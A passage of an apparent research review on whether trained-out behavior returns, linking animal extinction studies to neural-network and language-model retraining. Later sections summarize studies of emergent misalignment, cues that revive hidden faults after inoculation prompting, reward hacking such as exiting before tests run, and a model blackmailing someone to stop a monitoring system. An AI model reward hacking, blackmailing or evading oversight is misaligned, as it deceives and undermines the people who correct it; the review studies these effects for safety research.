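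Renewal also depended on how often the agents moved at random. Agents that rarely did so kept walking around the zone during extinction and never learned that it was harmless. Their avoidance had not been extinguished, so it could not return. Renewal was most reliable with a store of more than 4,000 records and random moves on about 25 to 35 percent of steps.

### Old data and dependence on context

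Agents with the small store lost their old behavior through catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new without the old data. The same weights produce both the old and the new outputs, so training only on new examples can change the old outputs without producing any error to correct them. Every trial adds at least one record, so a store of 150 records had lost all experience of context A by the 150th extinction trial at the latest. From then on the agent trained only on B, which also lowered its estimate for the left arm in A.

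The large store still held records of the left arm yielding 11 points under red light, next to newer records of it yielding 1 point under white light. A network can fit both only by using the color of the light. Walther and colleagues looked for this change by measuring how differently each layer of the network responded to images from the two contexts. At the end of training in A, the difference was clear in the input but weak in the upper layers, so the network assigned the left arm a similar value under either light. After extinction, the upper layers separated the contexts more sharply than the input did, but only in agents with the large store. By the end of the last phase, when both contexts gave the same rewards, most of the separation had disappeared.

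These results support the prediction of renewal only when the agent keeps training on old records, a condition that the animal experiments did not reveal. Throughout extinction, those records trained the agent to turn left under red light, so the old behavior did not have to survive without practice. In agents without old data, the old behavior did not return, which contradicts the prediction. Developers who mix old data into retraining and leave the old rewards attached may also get a correction that works only in the new setting.

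These results also show a limit of shared error correction as an explanation. In the two-cue calculation for the Rescorla-Wagner rule, extinction in a new chamber left the cue with about half its strength, because the rest of the correction went to the chamber. The weights of a deep network share an error in a similar way, yet the agents with the small store showed no renewal. This is probably because their upper layers barely distinguished red light from white, so there was no separate representation of the context to take up part of the correction. If so, shared error correction protects old learning only when the network already represents the two contexts differently.

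### Deleted grammar rules

Luo and colleagues retrained small transformers without any old data and found that much of the old learning survived for a long time. They used an artificial grammar so they could check exactly which rules a model still produced and which it could still interpret.

The grammar builds each sequence as a tree. One hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 visible symbols. In the main experiment, each hidden symbol had six possible expansions with the same meaning. The model learned to predict the next visible symbol. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of each symbol's expansions and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three. They tracked the effect in three ways.

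- **Production:** They had the model write thousands of sequences and counted how many expansions used a deleted rule. The share was about half before fine-tuning.
- **Representation:** They swapped one expansion in a sequence for a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal activity for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model represents the synonyms alike.
- **Use in context:** They gave the model sequences whose earlier parts used deleted rules, and measured how well it predicted a last symbol that followed the remaining rules.

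Production of the deleted rules fell to nearly zero at all four levels. The similarity score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps, during which the model could still use deleted rules in the context to predict what came next. These predictions got worse when the similarity score fell.

The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each adjustment. The time needed to suppress production was proportional to 1/η, and the time needed to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η². Raising the learning rate tenfold thus made suppression about 10 times faster and the loss of representations about 100 times faster. Developers who cut the learning rate to a tenth and train for ten times as many steps therefore suppress the behavior equally well but make only a tenth of the progress toward erasing its representations.

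This fits their account of consistent and random steps. They also tested that account by changing the training loss so that it stopped lowering a symbol's probability once the symbol was about 3,000 times less likely than the model's most likely symbol. Production of the deleted rules then leveled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

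Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, can speed up the erasure. It acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, so η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 give 100,000 steps. When this was less time than the random changes would have needed to erase the representations, the representations disappeared earlier. Weight decay did not change how soon the model stopped producing the deleted rules.

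### Relearning before and after the slow loss

Luo and colleagues then retrained the models on the full grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 percent of expansions at a given level, and compared this count with the count for a network learning the grammar from random weights.

If retraining began after production had stopped but before the representations decayed, the fine-tuned model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than the new network learned them. The advantage was largest for the highest level. But the fine-tuned model was slower on the simplest rules, at the bottom level, because it first had to undo the suppression, while the new network needed only a few steps to learn them. If retraining began after the representations had decayed, the fine-tuned model was faster only at the highest level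 and slower at the other three.

A single training method thus produced both fast and slow relearning, as extinction does in animals. Relearning also began to slow while the representations were still intact, because longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable. These results come from a single training run, and a new network is an imperfect comparison because it also lacks the fine-tuned model's knowledge of the remaining rules.

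The experiment with two languages had a better comparison, a model that had previously learned only English and so knew a good deal about language in general but had no French to recover. The bilingual model, which had about 34 million parameters, had learned from documents that switched between English and French at random from sentence to sentence. During fine-tuning on English alone, its representations of French began to deteriorate after about step 100, well after it had nearly stopped writing French. When Luo and colleagues returned to mixed text at step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. When they returned to it at step 1,000 or later, recovery took far longer, almost as long as the comparison model took to learn French.

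This supports the prediction of rapid reacquisition, but only for a limited time. Results were similar for English and Turkish, whose grammars differ much more, so the effect does not require the languages to be closely related. In pretrained coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use one formatting style instead of several, the two losses separated in only some cases. The size of the gap in the artificial grammar therefore does not reliably predict how long an old behavior remains easy to restore in a large model.

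### Deleted rules in the prompt

Luo and colleagues tested whether the deleted rules would return without further training. They gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, in which about half of the expansions used deleted rules, and had the model write the second half.

The model continued almost entirely with the remaining rules. At the three lower levels, it almost never used the deleted rules, and it used them even less as fine-tuning went on. At the top level, which joins the two halves, a few percent of sequences used a deleted rule, in addition to a small number of cases where no remaining rule would fit. Deleted rules became more common at the top level much later in fine-tuning, but Luo and colleagues don't count this as a recovery. By then the model could no longer interpret first halves written with deleted rules, so it often wrote a second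 half that didn't match, and some of these mismatches happened to form a deleted rule.

This result counts against the prediction of renewal. The prompts contained deleted rules, a feature of the original training that fine-tuning had removed. In the original training, each of the seven expansions in the first half of a sequence had an even chance of using a deleted rule, so only about one sequence in 128 had a first half without any. In fine-tuning, every first half was free of deleted rules. The correction could have become tied to their absence, but it carried over to these prompts.

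The reason may be the same as for the maze agents with the small store. In the original grammar, each expansion was independent of the others, so a deleted rule early in a sequence never made another deleted rule more likely later. The model had learned to represent synonyms alike, and nothing in fine-tuning trained it to distinguish them. The bilingual model's predictions of French sentences also got worse early in fine-tuning, even when the preceding sentences were French. In its training text, the language of one sentence had not predicted the language of the next.

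Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it implies that renewal without old data is more likely when the restored feature predicted the old behavior during the original training. A prompt that only resembles the old data may not be enough.

### Recovery from training on something else

The nearest counterpart of spontaneous recovery in a network is the return of an old behavior during training on unrelated data. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) use a geometric argument to claim that such training should usually improve performance on forgotten material at first.

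They treat all the weights of a network as the coordinates of one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. One point in this space gives perfect performance on the old task. After some forgetting, the network is at a distance r from it. Training on an unrelated task then moves the network in a straight line toward a new point, which lies at a distance d from the old one. In a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, then after a fraction t of the journey the squared distance from the old point is

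(1 − t)²r² + t²d²

Suppose that d is three times r. The squared distance starts at r², falls to 0.9r² a tenth of the way along, returns to r² a fifth of the way along, and keeps growing. If performance on the old task depends on this distance, it should improve slightly and then get worse.

The directions need not be exactly perpendicular. Harvey and Stone picture the network on the surface of a sphere of radius r around the old point. The distance fails to shrink only if the network lies on the part of the surface that faces the new point. When d is 1.41 times r, that part is 25 percent of a circle in two dimensions, 15 percent of a sphere in three, and close to zero in hundreds of dimensions.

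To test the argument, they trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 pairs of input and output patterns. They made it partly forget these by training it on five new pairs, then trained it on five more. They repeated this 380 times with different combinations of new pairs. After one pass through the last five pairs, performance on the original task had improved in 241 runs, or 63 percent. After the fifth pass, it was better than at the start in fewer than half of the runs.

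The effect lasted longer when random changes to the weights caused the forgetting. Performance then improved in 248 of 380 runs after one pass, and more than half were still better after 50 passes. Harvey and Stone point out that only random changes meet the assumption that the network can be anywhere on the sphere. Because training moves the network in particular directions, the short-lived effect is more relevant to developers who retrain an agent.

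This is weak support for the prediction that old behavior increases during later training on other data. The experimenters counted how many runs improved but didn't report by how much, and all the runs shared one original task and a small pool of new ones. The improvement also might not come from the old learning. Harvey and Stone mention Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that training on the last task may shrink the network's outputs toward moderate values, which can reduce the average error on almost any task. Comparison with a network that had never learned the original task would show whether this was the cause.

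### Relearning part of what was lost

Hinton and David Plaut had found a related effect in 1987. After new training had degraded a network's memory of a set of associations, retraining on some of them also improved the rest. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove that this must happen in a simple type of network under certain conditions. They also cite an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, relearning some positions improved their memory of others, though not every such study has found this effect.

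Their network is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. It learns two sets of unrelated associations, which together number no more than its weights. Random noise in the weights then causes partial forgetting, and the network relearns only the second set.

The noise spreads evenly over all n dimensions of the weight space. Relearning n₂ associations corrects the weights in n₂ of those dimensions, which removes a fraction n₂/n of the squared noise. The error on the first set falls by the same fraction on average. In a network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, relearning one set removes about half the error on the other. The chance that the other set improves at all is 68 percent with two weights and one association in each set, and it approaches 100 percent as the network and the sets grow.

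Ordinary generalization cannot explain this, because the second set contains no information about the first. Stone and Jupp also prove that learning a new set of associations helps less than relearning an old one. Unlike the effect Harvey and Stone found, this recovery does not fade as training continues.

A few examples of an old behavior could therefore revive it in a retrained agent, even in cases the examples do not cover. This may also explain why relearning can be fast, since relearning each example helps to restore others. But the proof depends on how the network forgot what it had learned.

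*Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) replaces the random noise with decay, which multiplies every weight by the same number below 1. Relearning the second set now worsens performance on the first. After decay, every output is too small by the same proportion. The changes that repair the second set are unrelated to what the first set has lost, so they act as additional noise for the first set.

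If decay reduces each weight to a fraction r of its original value, the expected error per association in the first set is (1 − r)², in units where the average squared target is 1. In simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, relearning the second set roughly doubled this error. For example, halving the weights produces an error of 0.25, and relearning the second set raises it to about 0.50.

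The slow loss that Luo and colleagues measured resembled random noise when they trained without weight decay, and was closer to Stone and Jupp's decay when they used strong weight decay. Weight decay might therefore also limit how far partial relearning revives an old behavior. This is speculative because the proofs cover linear networks in which decay alone causes forgetting, whereas in actual retraining the new data keep adjusting the weights as they decay.

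### Learning within a single input

Extinction can also happen within a single input, while the parameters stay fixed. *Attention as Conditioning* derives how this works from linear attention, which linear transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. The model keeps a running table of associations, S. Each new item adds a cue, k, and an outcome, v, and the response to a cue is kS. The course of extinction depends on the rule for updating the table.

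| Rule | New value of S | Effect of presenting a cue p times without its outcome | Response after one new pairing, relative to a new cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | S + kᵀv | None | 11.04 times |
| Decay | γS + kᵀv | Response to every cue falls to γ^p of its former value | 8.16 times |
| Delta | S + βkᵀ(v − kS) | Response to that cue falls to (1 − β)^p of its former value | 1.06 times |

The formulas assume that each cue has length 1. The Hebbian rule cannot produce extinction, because a missing outcome has a value of zero and adds nothing to the table. The decay rule weakens the response no matter which cue appears, which is forgetting rather than extinction. Only the delta rule, the Rescorla-Wagner rule in another notation, reduces the response to the cue that has lost its outcome.

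The last column shows why a large advantage in relearning can mislead. With the Hebbian and decay rules, most or all of the old response remained before the new pairing. The delta rule had removed nearly all of it, and the old cue then had almost no advantage over a new one.

None of the three rules allows spontaneous recovery if the later cues do not overlap with the extinguished one. An update changes the response to the old cue only to the extent that the new cue overlaps with it. Without overlap, the response stays the same under the Hebbian and delta rules and keeps shrinking under the decay rule. This supports the expectation that time alone will not bring back an old behavior in a model.

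The proof does not cover later cues that overlap with the old one, models with several layers, or softmax attention, the standard form in transformers. For these cases there are only measurements. In 60 small trained models, some with softmax attention and some with two layers, the largest average rise for any type of model was 0.29 percent of the original response.

Renewal is different because part of the old association would survive if the input included features of the surroundings as well as the cue. The delta rule would then divide the correction between the cue and those features, as in the two-cue calculation.

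Even when extinction works only by unlearning, relearning can be faster than first learning. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, simulated conditioning in a network modeled on cortical neurons. Extinction reduced the network's prediction of the outcome almost to zero, but the neurons still responded slightly to the cue. The network then relearned the original outcome faster than it learned a new outcome for the same cue. Vafidis and Rangel acknowledge that their model cannot produce spontaneous recovery. Fast relearning therefore does not show that the original behavior remained intact and was only inhibited.

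## Trained-out behavior that returns with a cue in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

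The usual test has eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model grades each answer, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. In the original work, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 percent to 65 percent when the prompts resembled a coding task. The misalignment was therefore general, but it already depended on context before anyone tried to correct it.

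### Insecure code followed by ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned them again on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They then asked the eight questions both without special instructions and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. This comes close to ABA renewal because the models learned the fault in a coding context, were corrected in ordinary chat, and were returned to a coding context for half of the test, although the questions themselves were not about code.

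After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the questions used the coding format, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned. The experimenters sampled 100 answers per question from each of three training runs, so this is about 10 answers out of 2,400. A developer who tried 200 prompts in the coding format could easily see none. The paper gives the rate on plain questions as 0 in one place and 0.1 percent in another, which is too low for a precise comparison.

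The remaining misalignment is probably real, because GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in the coding format. In one corrected GPT-4o model, misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, with a different source of chat examples, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, where some misalignment remained even after about 43,000 chat examples.

It is less clear that the correction was tied to ordinary chat. If the corrected models started from the original rates, chat training reduced misaligned answers at least 200-fold on plain questions (from 20 percent to 0.1 percent or less) and about 160-fold with a coding cue (from 65 percent to 0.41 percent). If so, the correction carried over to the coding context almost completely, and the cue still made a difference mainly because misaligned answers had been more common with it from the start. However,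 the 65 percent may come from a different coding prompt. If the starting rate with the Python string was only 25 percent, the reduction was about 60-fold, and the correction carried over less well. Measuring the rates with the same prompt format before and after chat training would settle this.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code and the chat examples in a single round of training. The table compares the results.

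| Training | Model | Misaligned on plain questions | Misaligned with the coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | 0 to 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

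GPT-4o gave more than 50 times as many misaligned answers in the coding format after training on the mixture with 20 percent insecure code as it did after the sequence. It still gave some when only 5 percent of the mixture was insecure code. On plain questions, a model trained on 90 percent insecure code looked almost as safe as one trained on none.

The most likely reason is that the mixture keeps training the model to write insecure code until the end. Insecure answers appear only after coding prompts and good answers only after chat prompts, so a model can fit both by using the prompt's format as a cue. The maze agents with a large store of experience learned to use the color of the light for the same reason. In sequential training, the second round contains no insecure code, so nothing maintains the bad behavior in the coding context, and chat training can weaken it there too.

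The two experiments were not designed as a comparison, and they also used different amounts of data. A fair test would give two copies of a model the same examples, shuffled for one copy and in two blocks for the other. If the explanation is right, adding a few insecure examples to the chat phase should bring back much of the dependence on the cue.

A model can also learn such a rule from a difference in topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 percent of the time to a user who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers when the same questions had no connection to the sea. GPT-4.1 distinguished the two topics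 less reliably and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when 10 percent of the recipes were poisoned.

Mixing in harmless data does not always hide the fault. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and harmless chat, and 28.5 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were still misaligned. The training changed only a very small set of parameters added to one layer, which may have been too simple to represent a rule that depends on context. The models and the type of fault also differed between studies, so it is uncertain which differences mattered.

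### Faults that the training prompt permits

Developers can also try to prevent a fault from spreading by using inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the fault or says it is acceptable, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope training will link the bad answers to the instruction and not change the model's general behavior. The results show which cues can bring out a hidden behavior, although this is not retargeting because no old behavior is trained out.

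Inoculation prompting usually works on ordinary prompts. But Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that restoring the training instruction raised misaligned answers from 1.2 percent to 48.1 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model. That instruction described the assistant as malicious, so it was both a cue from training and a request for bad behavior.

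Harmless cues provide better evidence. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with a similar instruction, and some benign system prompts, including ones that asked for honesty, still made its answers misaligned. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In a related experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. When unrelated questions had a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o.

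It can be hard to guess which cues will bring a behavior back. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the training instruction encouraged surprising role-play. Restoring the instruction made the model identify itself as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without the instruction. Prompts that had the opposite meaning, or shared only a few words with the instruction, also brought the persona back, though much less consistently across training runs. With a different training instruction, only close paraphrases did so. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker in the instructions. Negating the instruction or replacing the marker with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behavior, but the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

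Kwon and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity predicts which cues work. For each system prompt, they recorded the activity just before the model began its answer and compared it with the average activity during the inoculated training. This similarity correlated with the rate of misaligned answers at 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a larger one. Similarity in the prompts' meaning correlated at only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the hidden behavior was writing in capital letters, similarity in activity again predicted the behavior strongly (0.90 and 0.92), while similarity in meaning was slightly misleading.

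These correlations do not prove that the internal similarity causes the behavior to return. But they fit the pigeon experiment by Peschken and colleagues, in which a small screen controlled behavior more than the whole arena did. Developers with access to a model's internal activity could use it to choose cues for testing, if they know what the faulty training data looked like.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that when the same fixed text accompanies every training example, a model may show what it learned only when that text is present. This can happen even if the text is an arbitrary instruction that doesn't explain the behavior. Inoculation prompting may therefore succeed partly because the model learns to depend on the training prompt.

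Several results go the other way, or at least limit the problem:

- When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself, the original instruction produced 11.6 percent misaligned answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Benign and opposite instructions produced none.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 18.4 percent misaligned answers under the original instruction after ordinary training on such data, but 3.1 percent when the training answers included the reasoning behind them.
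- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the false-trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 (0.42 percent). This agrees with the low rate that the original work had found for benign cues in that model.
- *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remained in 6.9-billion-parameter models even when the training instruction was present during the test.

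The triggers that remain also depend on the method of inoculation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, confirmed that ordinary inoculation prompts leave unexpected triggers. They also tried supplying the unwanted behavior during training through a removable set of weights. The simplest version of this method left fewer and much weaker triggers, but also preserved less of the behavior the developers wanted.

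### Cheating on tests and chat-based safety training

The largest reported effect after a correction comes from reinforcement learning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by making a program exit before its tests have run. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, the models became broadly misaligned, and safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But in agentic tests, where a model takes a series of actions to complete a task, up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained.

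This is a much more serious failure than 10 answers in 2,400. Both experiments corrected the model in ordinary chat and tested it elsewhere, so that shared design does not explain the difference in size. Agentic tasks may differ from chat more than a question with a formatting instruction does. The original reinforcement learning may also have produced a stronger tendency than fine-tuning on insecure code did. The figure "up to 70 percent" describes the worst results among several tests, not an average.

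Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently replicated the first part of this finding. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, including one in which they could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Instructions that permitted the cheating during training prevented this wider misalignment, although Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from them. They did not add chat-based safety training afterwards, so their replication does not cover the 70 percent result.

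In this case, an old behavior apparently survived outside the context where it was corrected. Developers who relied on chat tests at the end of safety training would have thought the misalignment was gone, although agentic tests would have revealed it immediately.

### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

Developers can make a model's behavior depend on a cue without harmful data or deliberate instruction. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn accidental patterns from training sets assembled from many sources. They traced several odd behaviors of the open model Tülu 3 to its published training data. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in those data, with 85 percent of the occurrences in a single set of coding problems. The trained model sometimes responds to formal language with code that nobody requested.

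Formatting can have the same effect. One set of mathematics problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and its answers often included calls to a Python tool that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model called the tool 50 percent more often, sometimes made up the output, and got fewer answers right. The habit persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

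The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the training data. About 250 examples, all in a similar question format, taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about who invented something, but the model also rejected true claims in that format. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims, had less of this problem. This shows that the data caused the mistaken rejections, which a correlation between prompts and behavior could not have established.

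Murray and colleagues also used an automated search to find similar failures in leading commercial models. In some searches, nearly every prompt the search kept produced an unwarranted refusal, but because the prompts were selected for failure, these rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Small changes in wording reduced the failures only slightly, so the models were not reacting to one exact phrase.

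Although none of this involves an objective that later training replaced, it makes the premise about detectable differences more plausible for language models, because their training data contain many accidental links between a format and a behavior. A correction is usually a separate data set, so its style could become another such link.

### Surviving learning or a learned distinction

A fault can come to depend on a cue in two ways, only the first of which is failed retargeting in the strict sense. The fault may survive from earlier training and reappear in contexts that a later correction did not cover. Alternatively, the training data may have paired the fault with one context and good behavior with another, so that the model learned the distinction directly.

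The mixed-data models and the inoculated models show a learned distinction, because their single round of training taught the fault in one context and never corrected it there. The sequential experiment shows surviving learning, since the chat examples did not contain the fault and the original model did not show it. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is best explained in the same way. But in the sequential experiment, the fault was already stronger in coding contexts before the correction began. That difference may also have survived, so the experiment cannot show how much the correction itself depended on the chat context.

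The kind of corrective training also matters. Epifano tested this on the model after it had learned from bad medical advice. Further training on 1,712 corrected medical answers reduced the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 28.5 percent to 2.4 percent, while the same number of ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9 percent. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrected versions of the original answers.

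A simple account based on context does not easily explain this result, because ordinary chat resembles the test questions more than medical advice does. It suggests that the medical corrections weakened something that the original fault and the general misalignment had in common. Answer length probably does not explain the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Emergent Mirage* that very fast corrections in this kind of experiment largely disappear when good and bad answers are equally long, but Epifano chose chat examples with answers about as long as the corrections. However, Epifano did not test the corrected models with medical cues, which might still trigger some of the fault.

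The most informative control so far is to correct the fault with the cue present. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with three inoculated models that had learned bad advice about extreme sports. The cue was the training instruction. The models behaved well without it, but 28.9 to 40.4 percent of their answers were misaligned when it was restored. The researchers collected fewer than 200 good answers from each model without the instruction, then trained that model to give the same answers with the instruction present.

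In these models, a small amount of corrective training with the cue instruction present reduced misaligned answers under that instruction by 96 to 100 percent. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction produced at most 3 percent misaligned answers. In two similar experiments with medical and financial advice, a general prompt that asked the model to be malicious still had some effect. Training on a similar amount of good data without the cue, 200 ordinary instructions, helped only partly, so the improvement did not come just from more training.

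Gautam and colleagues started with models that had already learned a distinction, so their experiment does not show whether the correction of an older fault depends on context. To find out, developers could teach a model the fault equally in two formats, check that it appears equally often in both, then correct some copies of the model in one format and some in the other. Campese and colleagues used the same logic when they extinguished responses to a tone in one box and to a noise in another.

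If each copy later shows the fault mainly in the format where nobody corrected it, the copies have retained the old learning and the correction depends on context. If the fault is equally rare in both formats, the differences in earlier experiments probably came from the first training. A third format, new to all the copies, would show which behavior they default to in unfamiliar settings. The experiment would also need copies that never learned the fault but received the same corrections, in case a format alone makes some answers look misaligned.

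## Trained-out behavior that returns with further training, and methods that slow it

A cue can bring back a trained-out behavior without changing the model. Further training, which most models go through, can also bring it back. Developers keep teaching a model new skills, and once they publish its parameters, anyone can fine-tune it. The old behavior may return even if the new data contain no examples of it.

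### Two trained faults

Luxi He, Pengcheng Jiang and colleagues measured both kinds of return in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained two faults into separate copies. To teach hint-following, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four-fifths of these came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor had chosen it or a line of fake grading code. The sample answers began with normal reasoning, mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong option. They produced the other fault, emergent misalignment, by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

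The researchers then tried to train each fault out. To remove hint-following, they used 1,000 new questions with hints, paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. They used 500 general safety examples for emergent misalignment because it has no single cue to target. They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and their own method, PEARL, which trains a model to recover from partly written bad answers.

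Before any correction, the model followed the hint and switched to the wrong option on 70.3 percent of the questions that it answered correctly without a hint.

| Correction | Hint-following right afterwards | After 500 examples of the old behavior | After 2,000 examples of the old behavior | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
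| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The rise to 11.1 percent after unrelated training may be spontaneous recovery, or the reasoning data may have moved the corrected model back toward its ordinary behavior without reviving the trained fault. GPT-OSS-20B followed hints on 26.1 percent of such questions before anyone taught it to. Training the untouched model on the same reasoning data would help separate these explanations. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model with the same fault, the rate after supervised fine-tuning rose only from 3.9 to 4.5 percent, which is within the variation between training runs.

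In one case, unrelated training even largely removed the fault. Reinforcement learning had failed in Qwen3-4B, leaving hint-following at 74.8 percent and cutting the model's accuracy without hints to 25.1 percent. Training on the reasoning data reduced hint-following to 5.2 percent and doubled accuracy without hints, probably because it repaired the model's general abilities.

Emergent misalignment did not return after training on the reasoning data. Misaligned answers fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent in the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning, and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points with the other methods. This counts against the prediction that unrelated training revives old behavior. The test was lenient, though, because half of the reasoning examples were coding problems with ordinary solutions, which may have counteracted the misalignment learned from insecure code.

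A low rate of the unwanted behavior can also mislead if the correction has damaged the model. Gradient-ascent unlearning, which makes unwanted responses less probable, cut hint-following in Qwen3-4B to 0.6 percent, but the model then answered fewer than 1 percent of the hinted questions correctly.

### Relearning compared with first learning

The rise to 35.5 percent after 2,000 examples of the old behavior does not show savings, because the hint-following results include no untouched model trained on the same examples in the same way. The original faulty model is not a substitute, because it went through its 2,000 examples three times in small batches, for about 190 parameter updates, compared with about 16 during relearning.

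The insecure-code results seem to include the right kind of comparison. One row, labeled only "Base", starts at the untouched model's alignment score, so it almost certainly shows that model learning from insecure code for the first time. The models in the last two rows received a short round of supervised fine-tuning before their main correction.

| Model | Misaligned answers at the start | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
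|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Corrected by supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Corrected by reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Corrected by PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

All three corrected models relearned the fault more slowly than the untouched model learned it. This is the opposite of rapid reacquisition and resembles the slow relearning of animals after long extinction. The correction probably left something that resists the fault, which could be masking savings. A better comparison would be a model that received the same correction before any training on insecure code.

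Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, got around this problem by making their models behave alike before relearning began. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and another, which they call the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions for both languages, reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

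KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability that the oracle gives to a possible next word x, and Q(x) is the probability from the model that copies the oracle. The sum is zero when P and Q are equal for every word, and training brought it close to zero.

Finally, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, even though their outputs had been almost identical. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The result was the same when the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

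This is strong evidence of savings and supports the premise that the basis of an old behavior can survive after training has corrected the outputs. But perhaps only the ability survived, and not a tendency to use it, as with the French in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

### Practice at recovering from the old behavior

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a particular reason to stop before it reaches what is left of a fault. In the version that He, Jiang and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares the reward r of each answer with the group's average μ and spread σ:

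A = (r − μ) / σ

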